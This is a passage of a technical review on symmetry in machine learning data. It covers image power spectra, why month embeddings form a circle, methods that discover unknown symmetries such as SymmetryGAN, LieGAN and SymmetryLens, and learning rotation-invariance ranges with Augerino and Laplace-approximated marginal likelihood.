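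Millane, Alzaidi and Hsiao, in *Scaling and Power Spectra of Natural Images*, tried to separate the causes by simulation. Images of opaque discs gave an exponent of about 2.8 for each of several power-law distributions of disc size. An exponential distribution of sizes gave a similar exponent, but the spectrum followed a power law over a slightly narrower range. Blurring the edges of the discs raised the exponent to between 4.0 and 4.6, and the spectrum no longer followed a clear power law. They concluded that a power-law spectrum requires edges and that a power-law distribution of sizes extends its range. But the largest discs in their power-law images were only five times as wide as the smallest, so the simulation is a weak test of what happens when the largest objects are hundreds of times the size of the smallest.

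Opacity matters less than either side's examples suggested. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that if the circles' sizes follow a power law and the pixels are much farther apart than the smallest circle is wide, making the circles partly transparent only multiplies the correlation by a constant. This may explain why mammograms, in which tissues show through one another, also have power-law spectra.

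The explanations based on edges and on object sizes are compatible. Batterman and Woodward point out that smooth regions separated by sharp edges produce a power law only if the regions occur at every scale. They might do so because objects can be at any distance from the camera, which Ruderman suggests as a source of the symmetry. If so, the symmetry depends on how people take the photographs. For example, a collection of passport photographs would have a typical scale, because every face is about the same size.

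A photograph's label can change with scale even if the distribution of photographs is symmetric under rescaling. Zooming in on a photograph labelled "forest" may leave only the bark of one tree. The zoomed photograph could be just as typical of the collection as the original, but the label "forest" would be wrong.

### Months on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a symmetry in how often words occur near each other. They took 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart, giving more weight to closer pairs. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of the pair i and j. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. For the names of months, Karkada and colleagues found that, approximately,

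Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C(d),

where d is the number of months between them, counted the shorter way round the calendar. C(d) is larger for months that are closer together. Relative to chance, January and March therefore occur together about as often as June and August. The factors Pᵢ and Pⱼ allow for some months being mentioned more often than others.

The transformation here moves every month forward by the same interval. This leaves C(d) unchanged because the intervals between months stay the same. The symmetry covers only the relations among the twelve names. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so replacing each month in real sentences with the month six months later would produce unusual text.

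Karkada and colleagues show that this symmetry explains why the word embeddings of the months form a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main directions of variation. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and programs such as word2vec learn them from how often words occur together.

The explanation starts from a table M with a row and a column for each month. Each entry measures how far Pᵢⱼ exceeds PᵢPⱼ and is close to the logarithm of their ratio. The entry depends only on the interval between the two months, so M is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Its eigenvectors are the lists of numbers that M multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training an embedding approximately finds the eigenvectors of the whole vocabulary's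 table. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size.

The four seasons make a small example. Suppose that the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
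| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) leaves the vector unchanged. Using these two eigenvectors as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced on a circle. A third eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), gives every season the same coordinate and disappears when we subtract the average. The fourth, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of zero.

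For twelve months, number the months j = 0 to 11, let c(d) be the entry of M for months d apart, and try the list vⱼ = cos(2πnj/12), where n is a whole number. Entry i of Mv is the sum of c(d) cos(2πn(i + d)/12) over all twelve shifts d. By the formula for the cosine of a sum, this equals

cos(2πni/12) · Σ c(d) cos(2πnd/12) − sin(2πni/12) · Σ c(d) sin(2πnd/12).

The second sum is zero, because d months forward and d months back have the same c but opposite sines. This leaves the original list times the constant Σ c(d) cos(2πnd/12), so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same steps show that the sine is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

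With n = 1, the cosine and sine complete one cycle a year and place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle. This pair has the largest eigenvalue apart from that of the constant list, because c falls smoothly as months get farther apart. Pairs with larger n add smaller oscillations that complete n cycles a year. Moving every month forward by one rotates the circle by 30 degrees, so the symmetry in the counts makes the embedding equivariant, not invariant, to a shift of months.

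### Evidence from embeddings and language models

The Wikipedia embeddings and the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, both formed the predicted circle. Historical years do not repeat, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, and both kinds of model had one. For the 48 contiguous US states, a table based only on the distances between them roughly reproduced the main patterns in the models.

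The fit is imperfect. "May" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the main directions of the Wikipedia embeddings. In Gemma, "May" moved into place once the prompt made clear that it was a month. The many articles about the two world wars bent the curve of years. The formula did not fit how often a month occurs near itself, and the theory predicted the relative sizes of the coordinates better than their absolute sizes. Karkada and colleagues attribute the mismatch in absolute sizes to the simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for the real counts.

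A further experiment tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues describe it as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table of counts instead. They set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, as if the months were unrelated, and kept the counts for all other words. Embeddings with 1,000 coordinates still placed the months on a circle in the right order, with "May" again left out, and approximately recovered the deleted values.

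The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near winter months and "beach" near summer ones, so months close together in the year appear near similar words. When Karkada and colleagues kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They did not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by comparing them with the embeddings of the months, so those words were bound to help. Words picked at random also helped, but more of them were needed.

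Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which every seasonal word is most common at a particular time of year. If the rise and fall around that time has the same shape for every word, how often two words occur together depends only on the interval between their peak times. The main eigenvalues then grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the edit changes only 144 entries, so it hardly affects the main eigenvectors when the vocabulary is large enough.

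This makes it more likely that the symmetry reflects the seasons and not a quirk of how writers list months. But the symmetry is in counts of word pairs, averaged over millions of articles, and we can't tell from these counts whether shifting the months would change the correct label in a given task. For example, moving every date in a story forward by a month leaves the answer to "How long did the journey take?" nearly unchanged but makes the answer to "When did it begin?" wrong.

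## Recovering a transformation that nobody has named in advance

The tests and measurements described so far all start with a transformation chosen in advance, such as a mirror reflection, a quarter turn or a change of scale. Other methods search for the transformation. Most of them describe it by its generator, so they search by adjusting a table of numbers.

Write an example x as a list of n numbers and the generator as an n-by-n matrix G. The transformed example is

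x′ = exp(tG)x, where exp(tG) = I + tG + (tG)²/2 + (tG)³/6 + …

Here I is the matrix that changes nothing, and t sets how far the transformation goes. For points in a plane, take the matrix G that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Applying it twice gives (−a, −b), so G² = −I, and the series adds up to cos(t) I + sin(t) G, a rotation by the angle t. A program that hasn't been given rotation in advance could therefore discover it by adjusting the four entries of G. The number of entries grows as the square of the number of values in each data point. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a generator that can mix them freely has 614,656 entries.

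*A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to Rajesh Rao and Daniel Ruderman, who in the late 1990s learned generators that describe how one image changes into another. *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks* (2023) also starts from deliberately transformed examples, and learns how to combine generators from a given list. An ordinary dataset has no record of such changes, so a method needs another criterion for recognising a symmetry.

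### Too many maps preserve a distribution

Distribution symmetry, the obvious criterion, requires only that a map leave the dataset as a whole looking the same, and far too many maps do this.

Suppose the data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding 0.3 to each, and subtracting 1 from any result above 1, leaves them spread evenly. So does adding any other amount, replacing each number x with 1 − x, or cutting the interval into ten equal pieces and shuffling them. Whether adding 0.3 is a meaningful symmetry depends on what the numbers stand for, which can differ even when the numbers are identical. If x is a compass direction, measured as a fraction of a full turn, adding 0.3 is a rotation by 108 degrees. If x is the brightness of a pixel, adding 0.3 turns light greys into dark ones and has no obvious meaning.

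Desai, Nachman and Thaler (2021), in *SymmetryGAN*, show that uneven distributions have the same problem. Let F(x) be the share of the data below x. For continuous data, F(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − F(x). The map g(x) = F⁻¹(1 − F(x)) therefore preserves the distribution, by swapping each value with the one equally far from the other end of the ranking. Take waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so that F(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The map is then g(x) = −ln(1 − e^(−x)), which swaps a wait of 0.1 minutes with one of 2.35 minutes. Short waits are much more common than long ones, yet no classifier could tell the original collection from the swapped one. (Because this map stretches some intervals and squeezes others, the condition for symmetry needs a correction factor: p(x) = p(g(x)) |g′(x)|. For rotations and reflections the factor is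 1.)

Desai and colleagues therefore require a symmetry to preserve a reference distribution as well. They choose a uniform distribution over the whole space, so the map must preserve volume. This rules out the swapped waiting times, but in two dimensions it still allows many odd maps, such as sending (a, b) to (a, b − a²), which bends the plane but preserves area. So they also restrict their search to linear maps, optionally followed by a shift.

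Requiring the maps to be linear does not remove all the unwanted ones either. A quarter turn changes a two-dimensional bell curve that has twice as much variance in one direction as in the other. But squeezing the long axis to match the short one, rotating, and then stretching the axis back preserves both the distribution and the area. A bell curve in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 independent generators of this kind. If the 784 pixels of a digit image followed such a distribution, there would be 306,936 generators, and nothing in the distribution would distinguish those that shift or rotate the picture.

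### Adversarial matching

SymmetryGAN adapts a technique known as generative adversarial training, in which two models improve by competing:

1. Choose a family of maps with adjustable numbers, such as g(x) = b + cx, and set the numbers at random.
2. Train a classifier to tell original examples from transformed ones.
3. Adjust the map so that the classifier does worse.
4. Alternate between training the classifier and adjusting the map until the classifier can only guess.

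In the test on mirrored photographs, the transformation stayed fixed while a classifier learned to detect it. Here the transformation also changes, until the classifier can no longer detect it.

Desai and colleagues first tried this on samples from normal distributions. One had a mean of 0.5, so its only linear symmetries are x and 1 − x. Runs that started with a negative slope c converged to 1 − x, and runs that started with a positive c converged to x, which changes nothing. A badly chosen family of maps can produce a false symmetry. When the researchers allowed only maps of the form 1 + cx, runs that started with a positive c converged to 1 + 0.5x, which does not preserve the distribution. Training a new classifier on the result exposes such failures.

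They then tested the method on simulated particle collisions, each producing two narrow sprays of particles called jets. The jets fly off in nearly opposite directions, so turning both by the same angle around the beam should be a symmetry, but turning them by different angles should not. The method started from unrelated angles and ended with equal ones. In a wider search over all rotations of the four numbers that describe a collision, the maps it found kept the jets' directions almost evenly spread. A standard measure of departure from evenness averaged 0.006 for one jet and 0.009 for the other, compared with 0.37 and 0.34 for random rotations.

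Each run of SymmetryGAN yields a single map. *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Walters and colleagues, 2023) introduced LieGAN, which learns generators instead. It builds each transformation as exp(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …), where the matrices Lᵢ are the generators and the weights wᵢ are random. The classifier must then be unable to tell transformed examples from the originals across a whole family of transformations. One penalty discourages transformations that leave the examples almost unchanged, and another discourages generators that duplicate each other.

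LieGAN's classifier receives each example with its label, so the method searches for transformations with p(gx, y) = p(x, y), a condition that combines distribution symmetry with label invariance. It may therefore miss a label invariance when the distribution is asymmetric, as with photographs of mugs. For rotations, Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect match is possible if the data are spread evenly along every orbit, though they acknowledge that real data often are not. They also prove, under weaker assumptions, that a partly correct set of generators scores better than an entirely wrong one.

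On simulated orbits of two bodies around each other, the generator that LieGAN learned had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the generator of rotations. This measure is 1 when two matrices are the same up to a positive scale factor and 0 when they are unrelated. Augerino, a method by Benton and colleagues for learning the range of a known transformation, reached only 0.488 after Yang and colleagues adapted it to search all linear generators. On the same data, SymmetryGAN found a quarter turn, which is a symmetry but only one of the family of rotations.

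In a harder case, Yang and colleagues applied LieGAN to two million simulated jets, labelled by whether they came from a top quark. Rotations and boosts, which are changes in the observer's speed, should not change the label. Together they have six generators, but the researchers allowed LieGAN seven. It returned approximations of the six, plus one that rescales energy and momentum by about the same factor. The method does not determine the number of generators, so someone has to judge whether the extra one is real. A classifier built on the learned symmetry was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for one built on the known symmetry and 93.4% for a version of that second classifier without the symmetry.

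The boosts also show that LieGAN accepts approximate symmetries. The distribution of the jets' momenta cannot be exactly symmetric under all boosts, because boosts form a non-compact group. LieGAN can find them only because moderate boosts change the distribution little.

*LieAugmenter* (2025) describes LaLiGAN, which extends LieGAN to nonlinear symmetries. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Park and others that applies flow matching to continuous groups of transformations. Flow matching trains a network to move random samples gradually from one distribution to another.

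### Reading generators out of a trained network

A method can also use labels to exclude unwanted maps, such as one that preserves the distribution of digits but turns 3s into 5s. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) trains an ordinary network to predict the labels and then calculates which generators leave its output unchanged.

Let F(x) be the network's output. If F stays the same when x moves slightly in the direction Gx, then

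Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ) Gᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of i and j. The slopes ∂F/∂xᵢ come from the trained network and the xⱼ from an example, so only the entries of G are unknown. Each example supplies one linear equation for them.

Suppose the network has learned F = a² + b² for points (a, b) in a plane. Its slopes are 2a and 2b, and after division by 2 the equation becomes

G₁₁a² + (G₁₂ + G₂₁)ab + G₂₂b² = 0.

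The point (1, 0) gives G₁₁ = 0, (0, 1) gives G₂₂ = 0, and (1, 1) then gives G₁₂ + G₂₁ = 0. These three points are enough to show that G must be a multiple of the generator of rotation. With a real network the equations hold only approximately. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, ranks the possible generators by how nearly they satisfy all the equations. The smaller the remaining error, the more nearly invariant the network is.

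This procedure measures the model's invariance and does not require the data to be symmetric. Moskalev and colleagues tested it on an untrained network whose structure guaranteed invariance to rotations and reflections in five dimensions, and it recovered the symmetry perfectly. The procedure's results are therefore evidence about labels only as far as the network has learned them. The equations also give no information about parts of the input that never vary. If a corner pixel is zero in every image, any values for the entries of G that multiply it will satisfy the equations.

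An ordinary network trained on an artificial function with the same five-dimensional symmetry also yielded the right generators, even with a small training set. More data made the network more exactly invariant. For images, Moskalev and colleagues describe the full space of possible symmetries as "overwhelming". They blur the images and consider only linear transformations of the image plane, which reduces G to four numbers covering rotation, stretching and shear. They used this version on artificially rotated MNIST digits, so the search only had to distinguish rotation from a few other familiar transformations. Across their experiments, networks with more parameters learned more precise symmetries.

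In *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data*, Hu, Li and Lin (2025) extend this calculation to nonlinear generators. They write the generator as a weighted sum of terms from a chosen list, such as 1, x, u, x² and xu, where u is a quantity that varies with position x. The equations are still linear in the weights, and the number of near-perfect solutions gives the number of generators. The method can find only symmetries whose generators can be built from the listed terms. *LieDiscover* (2026) builds the list adaptively and compares the results with LieGAN's on data generated from physical equations, such as the heat and wave equations. *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields* (2025) instead explores restricting the search to transformations that preserve distances.

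### Locality and pixel shifts

Without labels, a method needs some other criterion for choosing a shift of the picture over the countless mixtures of pixels that also preserve the distribution. *SymmetryLens* (Efe and Ozakin, 2025) uses locality. Photographs consist of objects that each occupy a small region, so neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and distant ones less so. A one-pixel shift moves each pixel's value to a neighbour, whereas an arbitrary mixture can combine values from distant pixels.

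The method learns two things together, a transformation T and a filter that turns an example into a single number. It applies T repeatedly, forwards and backwards, and records the filter's reading each time. If T is a one-pixel shift and the filter picks out one pixel, the list of readings reproduces the original row of pixels. Training favours lists with four properties:

- Readings follow the same distribution at every position, and so do pairs of readings the same distance apart. This is an approximate check that T preserves the distribution.
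- Neighbouring readings are strongly correlated.
- The readings otherwise share as little information as possible.
- The list as a whole retains the information in the example, which prevents the method from mapping everything to the same value.

A shift of two pixels preserves the distribution as well as a shift of one, but it makes neighbouring readings less alike. Because the method favours similar neighbouring readings, it selects the smallest shift. Efe and Ozakin also require the transformation T to be linear and to preserve distances.

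They tested it on artificial signals of 33 numbers, each the sum of a few bumps at random positions plus noise. The learned shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the true one. They then shuffled the 33 positions identically in every signal, so that the symmetry became a seemingly arbitrary sequence of jumps. The method recovered this sequence with a similarity of at least 0.996, so it had inferred from the data alone which positions had been neighbours. On 27-pixel slices of MNIST digits, it found the one-pixel shift with a similarity of 0.999.

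Efe and Ozakin also compared the methods on signals of seven numbers that wrap around at the ends. SymmetryLens scored 0.958, SymmetryGAN 0.527 and LieGAN 0.425. The comparison favours a method designed to find the smallest step, because a shift by two positions is also an exact symmetry of these signals but would have scored 0.

SymmetryLens learns only one generator, and a flat image needs two, one for each direction. Efe and Ozakin expect it to handle about a hundred numbers per example without difficulty, but not the thousands in a typical image. Locality can also be a misleading guide to symmetry. Temperatures on Earth vary gradually in every direction, but their distribution is roughly symmetric only along lines of latitude, since the poles are colder than the equator. Efe and Ozakin say their method is unsuitable for such data.

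### Symmetry as missing frequencies

Karjol, Shubham and AP (2026) look for rotations that leave the label-predicting function unchanged, using the function's frequencies (*Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms*). Any rotation in an even number of dimensions splits into rotations of separate planes. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be an example's angles in two such planes, which turn at rates λ₁ and λ₂. The function is a sum of waves of the form exp(i(m₁θ₁ + m₂θ₂)), where m₁ and m₂ are whole numbers. Turning the planes for a time t multiplies each wave by exp(it(m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂)), so the function stays the same for all t only if every wave in it has m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ = 0.

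If both planes turn at the same rate, for example, the remaining waves have m₂ = −m₁, so the function depends only on the difference between the angles. The method learns the planes, the rates and the predictor together, and penalizes waves that should be absent. On a simulated double pendulum, the generator it learned had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the true one, compared with 0.923 for Augerino. The method can find only a single generator, which must be that of a rotation.

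All these methods fit a new model for each dataset. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (Karjol, Laxmi and AP, 2026) instead trains an estimator on about 40,000 artificial functions with known symmetries, so that the estimator can help find the symmetry of a new function from few examples.

The main methods differ in what they assume, but all rely heavily on data whose symmetry the researchers knew beforehand:

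| Source | What excludes unwanted maps | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Linearity, preservation of volume | Artificial samples, simulated collisions |
| Yang and colleagues | Linearity, labels | Simulated orbits, artificial functions, simulated jets |
| Moskalev and colleagues | Linearity, labels; for images, movements of the plane only | Artificial functions, artificially rotated digits |
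| Hu and colleagues | Labels or equations of motion, a list of allowed terms | Simulated physical systems, simulated jets |
| Efe and Ozakin | Linearity, preservation of distances, locality | Artificial signals, slices of handwritten digits |
| Karjol and colleagues | Labels, a single rotation | Simulated pendulum, simulated jets |

The slices of handwritten digits come closest to natural data. None of these experiments discovered an unfamiliar symmetry in ordinary photographs.

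### Finding a subgroup of a known group

A search is easier to analyse when the unknown transformations belong to a known finite group. Soleymani and colleagues study this case. Let K be the known group and H the subgroup of transformations that leave the label unchanged. Their algorithm looks for H as follows:

1. Draw a transformation g at random from K.
2. Fit a model f to the labelled examples twice, once freely and once with the constraint that f(gx) = f(x).
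3. Keep g if the constrained model's error on held-out examples is lower than the free model's, or higher by no more than a small margin.
4. Repeat with new draws.

Soleymani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, combining the transformations the algorithm keeps produces exactly H. Its running time is polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension of the data, the logarithm of the size of K, and 1/κ, where κ is a lower bound on the share of K that belongs to H.

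The algorithm never has to list the subgroups. Suppose each example has 20 features and K consists of all ways of flipping their signs. K then has about a million members but more than 10³⁰ subgroups. If the signs affect the label only through the sign of the product of the first two features, H contains the flips that change both of these features or neither, which make up half of K. About half of all draws then belong to H, and a number of draws from H proportional to the logarithm of its size is enough to generate all of it. If H contained only the transformation that changes nothing, κ would be about one in a million and the guarantee would be of little use.

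The theorem rests on several further assumptions:

- The examples are spread evenly over a smooth, bounded space without edges, and every transformation in K maps this space to itself and preserves distances. The result extends to uneven distributions with bounded density.
- Each label is a continuous function of the example plus random noise.
- This function belongs to a known finite-dimensional family or is very smooth. In the second case, the number of derivatives it must have, roughly speaking, exceeds half the dimension of the space.
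- The function is a random draw from those invariant under H, with no direction favoured. This makes it very unlikely to be nearly invariant under a larger group.

The paper is purely theoretical and does not discuss photographs, but natural images violate most of these conditions. Images are not spread evenly over their orbits. For example, a held-out set of upright digits has no labelled sideways digits, so it cannot be used to check whether a constraint on sideways digits is correct. Class labels jump from "cat" to "dog" instead of varying smoothly. Near-invariance is also common. Mirroring a photograph changes the right answer only in a few cases, such as when the task is to read a sign, and a finite test set may not contain enough of these cases to reject mirroring as an invariance.

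The requirement of a finite group is easier to meet. Quarter turns and reflections act exactly on a square image, but they have only eight combinations, so a researcher could test each one. Finer rotations require estimating values between pixels and cutting off the corners, so they satisfy the group's rules only approximately. If the invariance is only partial, as with rotations of up to 45 degrees, there is no subgroup for the algorithm to find.

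## How far a digit can be rotated before its label changes

A partial invariance holds only over a limited range of transformations. For example, a 6 can be rotated only so far before it reads as a 9. Several methods treat the size of this range, θ, as another parameter to learn from the training images.

### Why ordinary training does not find the range

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the training loss, which measures its errors on the training examples. Suppose training can also adjust an angle θ, and the network must give nearly the same output for all rotations of an image by up to θ in either direction. This requirement only rules out some functions the network could otherwise compute. A flexible network can already fit every training label when θ is zero, so a larger θ cannot lower the loss. A larger θ might improve accuracy on new digits, but the training loss does not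 measure that.

Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, confirmed this on MNIST digits rotated by random angles over the full circle. They let ordinary training adjust the ranges of six kinds of transformation, including rotation, and all six ranges stayed at zero.

Networks do not reliably extend an invariance from one digit to another. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) describes an experiment with digits rotated to evenly spaced angles. The training data included nine digits at every angle but lacked the upright images of the tenth, and three common kinds of network failed to extrapolate to the missing images.

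An engineer can choose θ by checking accuracy on held-out data, as many augmentation searches do, but this usually requires training many models. The methods below use only the training data.

### Augerino

Augerino, the method of Benton and colleagues, adds a reward for wide ranges to the training loss. For rotation, it works as follows:

1. For each training image x, draw a random number ε between −1 and 1 and rotate the image by the angle θε.
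2. Compute the network's loss on the rotated image, using the original label y.
3. Subtract λθ², where λ is a small positive constant.
4. Adjust the weights w and the range θ together to lower the result.

The quantity to minimise is therefore

L(θ, w) = E[ℓ(f(R(θε)x), y)] − λθ²,

where R(θε) is the rotation, f is the network with weights w, ℓ is its loss on one image, and E is the average over ε and the training images. Training can adjust θ in the same way as a weight because the pixels of the rotated image change smoothly with θ. To classify a new image, the program rotates it several times within the learned range and averages the network's outputs. With all six generators for flat images, Augerino learns six ranges, so it can allow rotation while ruling out stretching.

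The reward makes θ grow as long as wider rotations do not increase the errors. Benton and colleagues used pictures of Mario and Iggy, two video game characters, to show where this growth stops. They tilted each picture by up to 45 degrees from upright or upside down, and labeled it with both the character and which way up it was.

When the pictures are rotated by up to θ degrees, copies of the upright ones reach 45 + θ degrees from upright, and copies of the upside-down ones come as close to upright as 135 − θ degrees. The two groups meet when θ is 45. Beyond that, some copies look alike but have different labels, so no network can fit them all. The measured loss was almost flat up to 45 degrees and then rose sharply. Augerino settled near 45 degrees whether its starting range was too wide, too narrow or about right.

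The other two tests were of full invariance and no invariance:

| Images | Label | Angles in the data | Learned range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Digit | All | Approximately all rotations |
| Mario and Iggy | Character and which way up | Within 45° of upright or upside down | About 45° either way |
| Portraits | Angle of rotation | Within 90° of upright | Less than 0.2° in total |

On the rotated digits, Augerino reached 98.9% accuracy. Benton and colleagues knew of only one better result, from a network with rotation built into its design. Augerino was also trained on 9,000 rotated portraits of 30 people, where the network had to predict the angle of rotation. Any further random rotation would have hidden that angle, so the range of rotations it learned shrank almost to nothing.

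The learned range depends on which angles occur in the data as well as on where the labels change. If the researchers had tilted Mario and Iggy by at most 30 degrees, the two groups of copies would have met only at θ = 60, even with the same labelling rule. And if all the digits in the data are upright, the 4s place no limit on θ, because a flexible network can learn to recognise them at any angle without making errors elsewhere. Benton and colleagues describe Augerino as learning "the maximal possible augmentations that do not hurt training performance". This is the widest range consistent with the training labels, and it can be much wider than the range for which those labels provide evidence.

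### The marginal likelihood

A Bayesian alternative replaces the training loss with a quantity that can favour a constraint without a separate reward. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the training labels before it has learned from any of them. For data D, it is

p(D | θ) = ∫ p(D | w, θ) p(w) dw,

an average over all settings of the weights w, where p(w) is their assumed distribution before training.

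The marginal likelihood can favour an invariance. For example, suppose we have ten pairs of images, each a digit and a rotated copy, and every image is labelled "odd" or "even". A model that treats the two images in a pair as unrelated gives each of the four combinations of labels a probability of 1/4. An invariant model allows only matching labels, so "both odd" and "both even" each have a probability of 1/2. If the labels match in all ten pairs, the invariant model's marginal likelihood is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as high as the other model's, but if the labels differ in any pair, it is zero. After training, both models could fit ten matching pairs perfectly, so the training loss would not distinguish them.

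Van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, explain the same effect by splitting the data into parts:

p(y₁, y₂, y₃) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) p(y₃ | y₁, y₂).

Each factor measures how well the earlier labels predict the next ones. With a correct invariance, the model can use the label of a digit at one angle to predict the label of a similar digit at another, which raises the later factors. These factors fall if the invariance is false, because the model then makes confident wrong predictions.

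They tested the idea with Gaussian processes, which specify a probability distribution directly over functions and have good approximations of the marginal likelihood. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones after random rotations of up to 90 or up to 180 degrees in either direction. The method estimated the 90-degree limit well but underestimated the 180-degree limit.

The search for the best range can also fail even when the better range has the higher marginal likelihood. On fully rotated digits, models with rotation invariance fixed in advance had higher accuracy and higher marginal likelihood than models that had to learn it, so the learning procedure had not found the best solution.

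### How curvature favours an invariance

For a neural network, the integral over all the weights is too hard to compute. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with the height and width of the peak around the trained weights w*:

log p(D | θ) ≈ log p(D | w*, θ) + log p(w*) − ½ log |H/2π|.

The first two terms correspond to the usual training loss. H is the curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from w*, and |·| is the determinant. When the peak is broad, the determinant is small and many settings of the weights explain the data nearly as well as w*, which raises the marginal likelihood.

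To see how this favours invariance, take two images that are rotated versions of each other. For each image, list how much the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly. Let a and b be the squared lengths of these two lists, and φ the angle between them. For a network with a single output, and with the noise and the spread of the weights set to 1, the determinant of H is

1 + a + b + ab sin²φ.

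If the lists are unrelated, φ is 90 degrees, and with a = b = 10 the determinant is 121. An exactly invariant network treats the images identically, so the lists are the same, φ is zero, and the determinant is 21 for the same a and b. If the fit is equally good, the smaller determinant multiplies the marginal likelihood by √(121/21), or about 2.4. If the images have different labels, the invariant network fits them badly and the first term of the approximation falls.

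The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, so Immer and colleagues approximate H one layer at a time, using products of smaller tables. A cruder version that kept only the diagonal of H worked worse. Their full method, LILA, is slow. In one timing on photographs, a round of training took 1.9 seconds with either LILA or Augerino, but LILA needed another 34.5 seconds to update the ranges.

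### Accuracy on digits, clothes and photographs

Immer and colleagues compared LILA with Augerino and with a network that learned no invariance. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships). They also made altered versions of each dataset, with random rotations over the full circle or up to 90 degrees either way, shifts, or changes of size. These are some of the test accuracies for convolutional networks, a standard kind for images:

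| Dataset | No learned invariance | Augerino | LILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 99.1% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, up to 90° | 97.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, full circle | 96.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| FashionMNIST, original | 89.5% | 90.1% | 91.9% |
| FashionMNIST, up to 90° | 82.1% | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| FashionMNIST, full circle | 78.7% | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
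| CIFAR-10, up to 90° | 59.9% | 74.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, full circle | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |

The gains were largest on the rotated datasets, but LILA also improved accuracy on all three originals. With a larger network on the original CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.2% without a learned invariance, 87.7% with Augerino and 92.0% with LILA. Learned invariances also reduced the data needed. On fully rotated CIFAR-10, a network trained with LILA on a tenth of the photographs was as accurate as one trained on all of them without a learned invariance.

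These comparisons leave out hand-chosen augmentation, the practical alternative to learning the ranges. Benton and colleagues included it in their own CIFAR-10 test, which used a different network. Accuracy was 90.6% without augmentation and 92.6% with the usual flips, crops and colour adjustments. Augerino, which learns the ranges, reached 93.8% with four transformed copies of each training image, about a percentage point more than the usual augmentation, but only 92.2% with one copy.

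A method can improve accuracy without finding the right invariance. On some versions of CIFAR-10 with randomly resized images, LILA learned invariance to shifts instead of size. Immer and colleagues suggest that this happened because the method samples horizontal and vertical stretches independently, whereas the images were scaled equally in both directions. Accuracy on the resized images still rose from 66.1% to 76.0%.

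### The last-layer shortcut

In *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning*, Schwöbel, Ober and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation needed by replacing a network's last layer with a Gaussian process and computing the marginal likelihood for that layer only. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer predicts the label from these.

Training all the layers together failed even on rotated digits. The earlier layers overfitted, giving all training images of the same digit nearly identical features whatever their orientation. Making the last layer rotation-invariant then had little benefit, so the range of rotations did not grow. Alternating between training the earlier layers and training the last layer with its ranges solved this and gave 99.0% accuracy on rotated MNIST, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary network.

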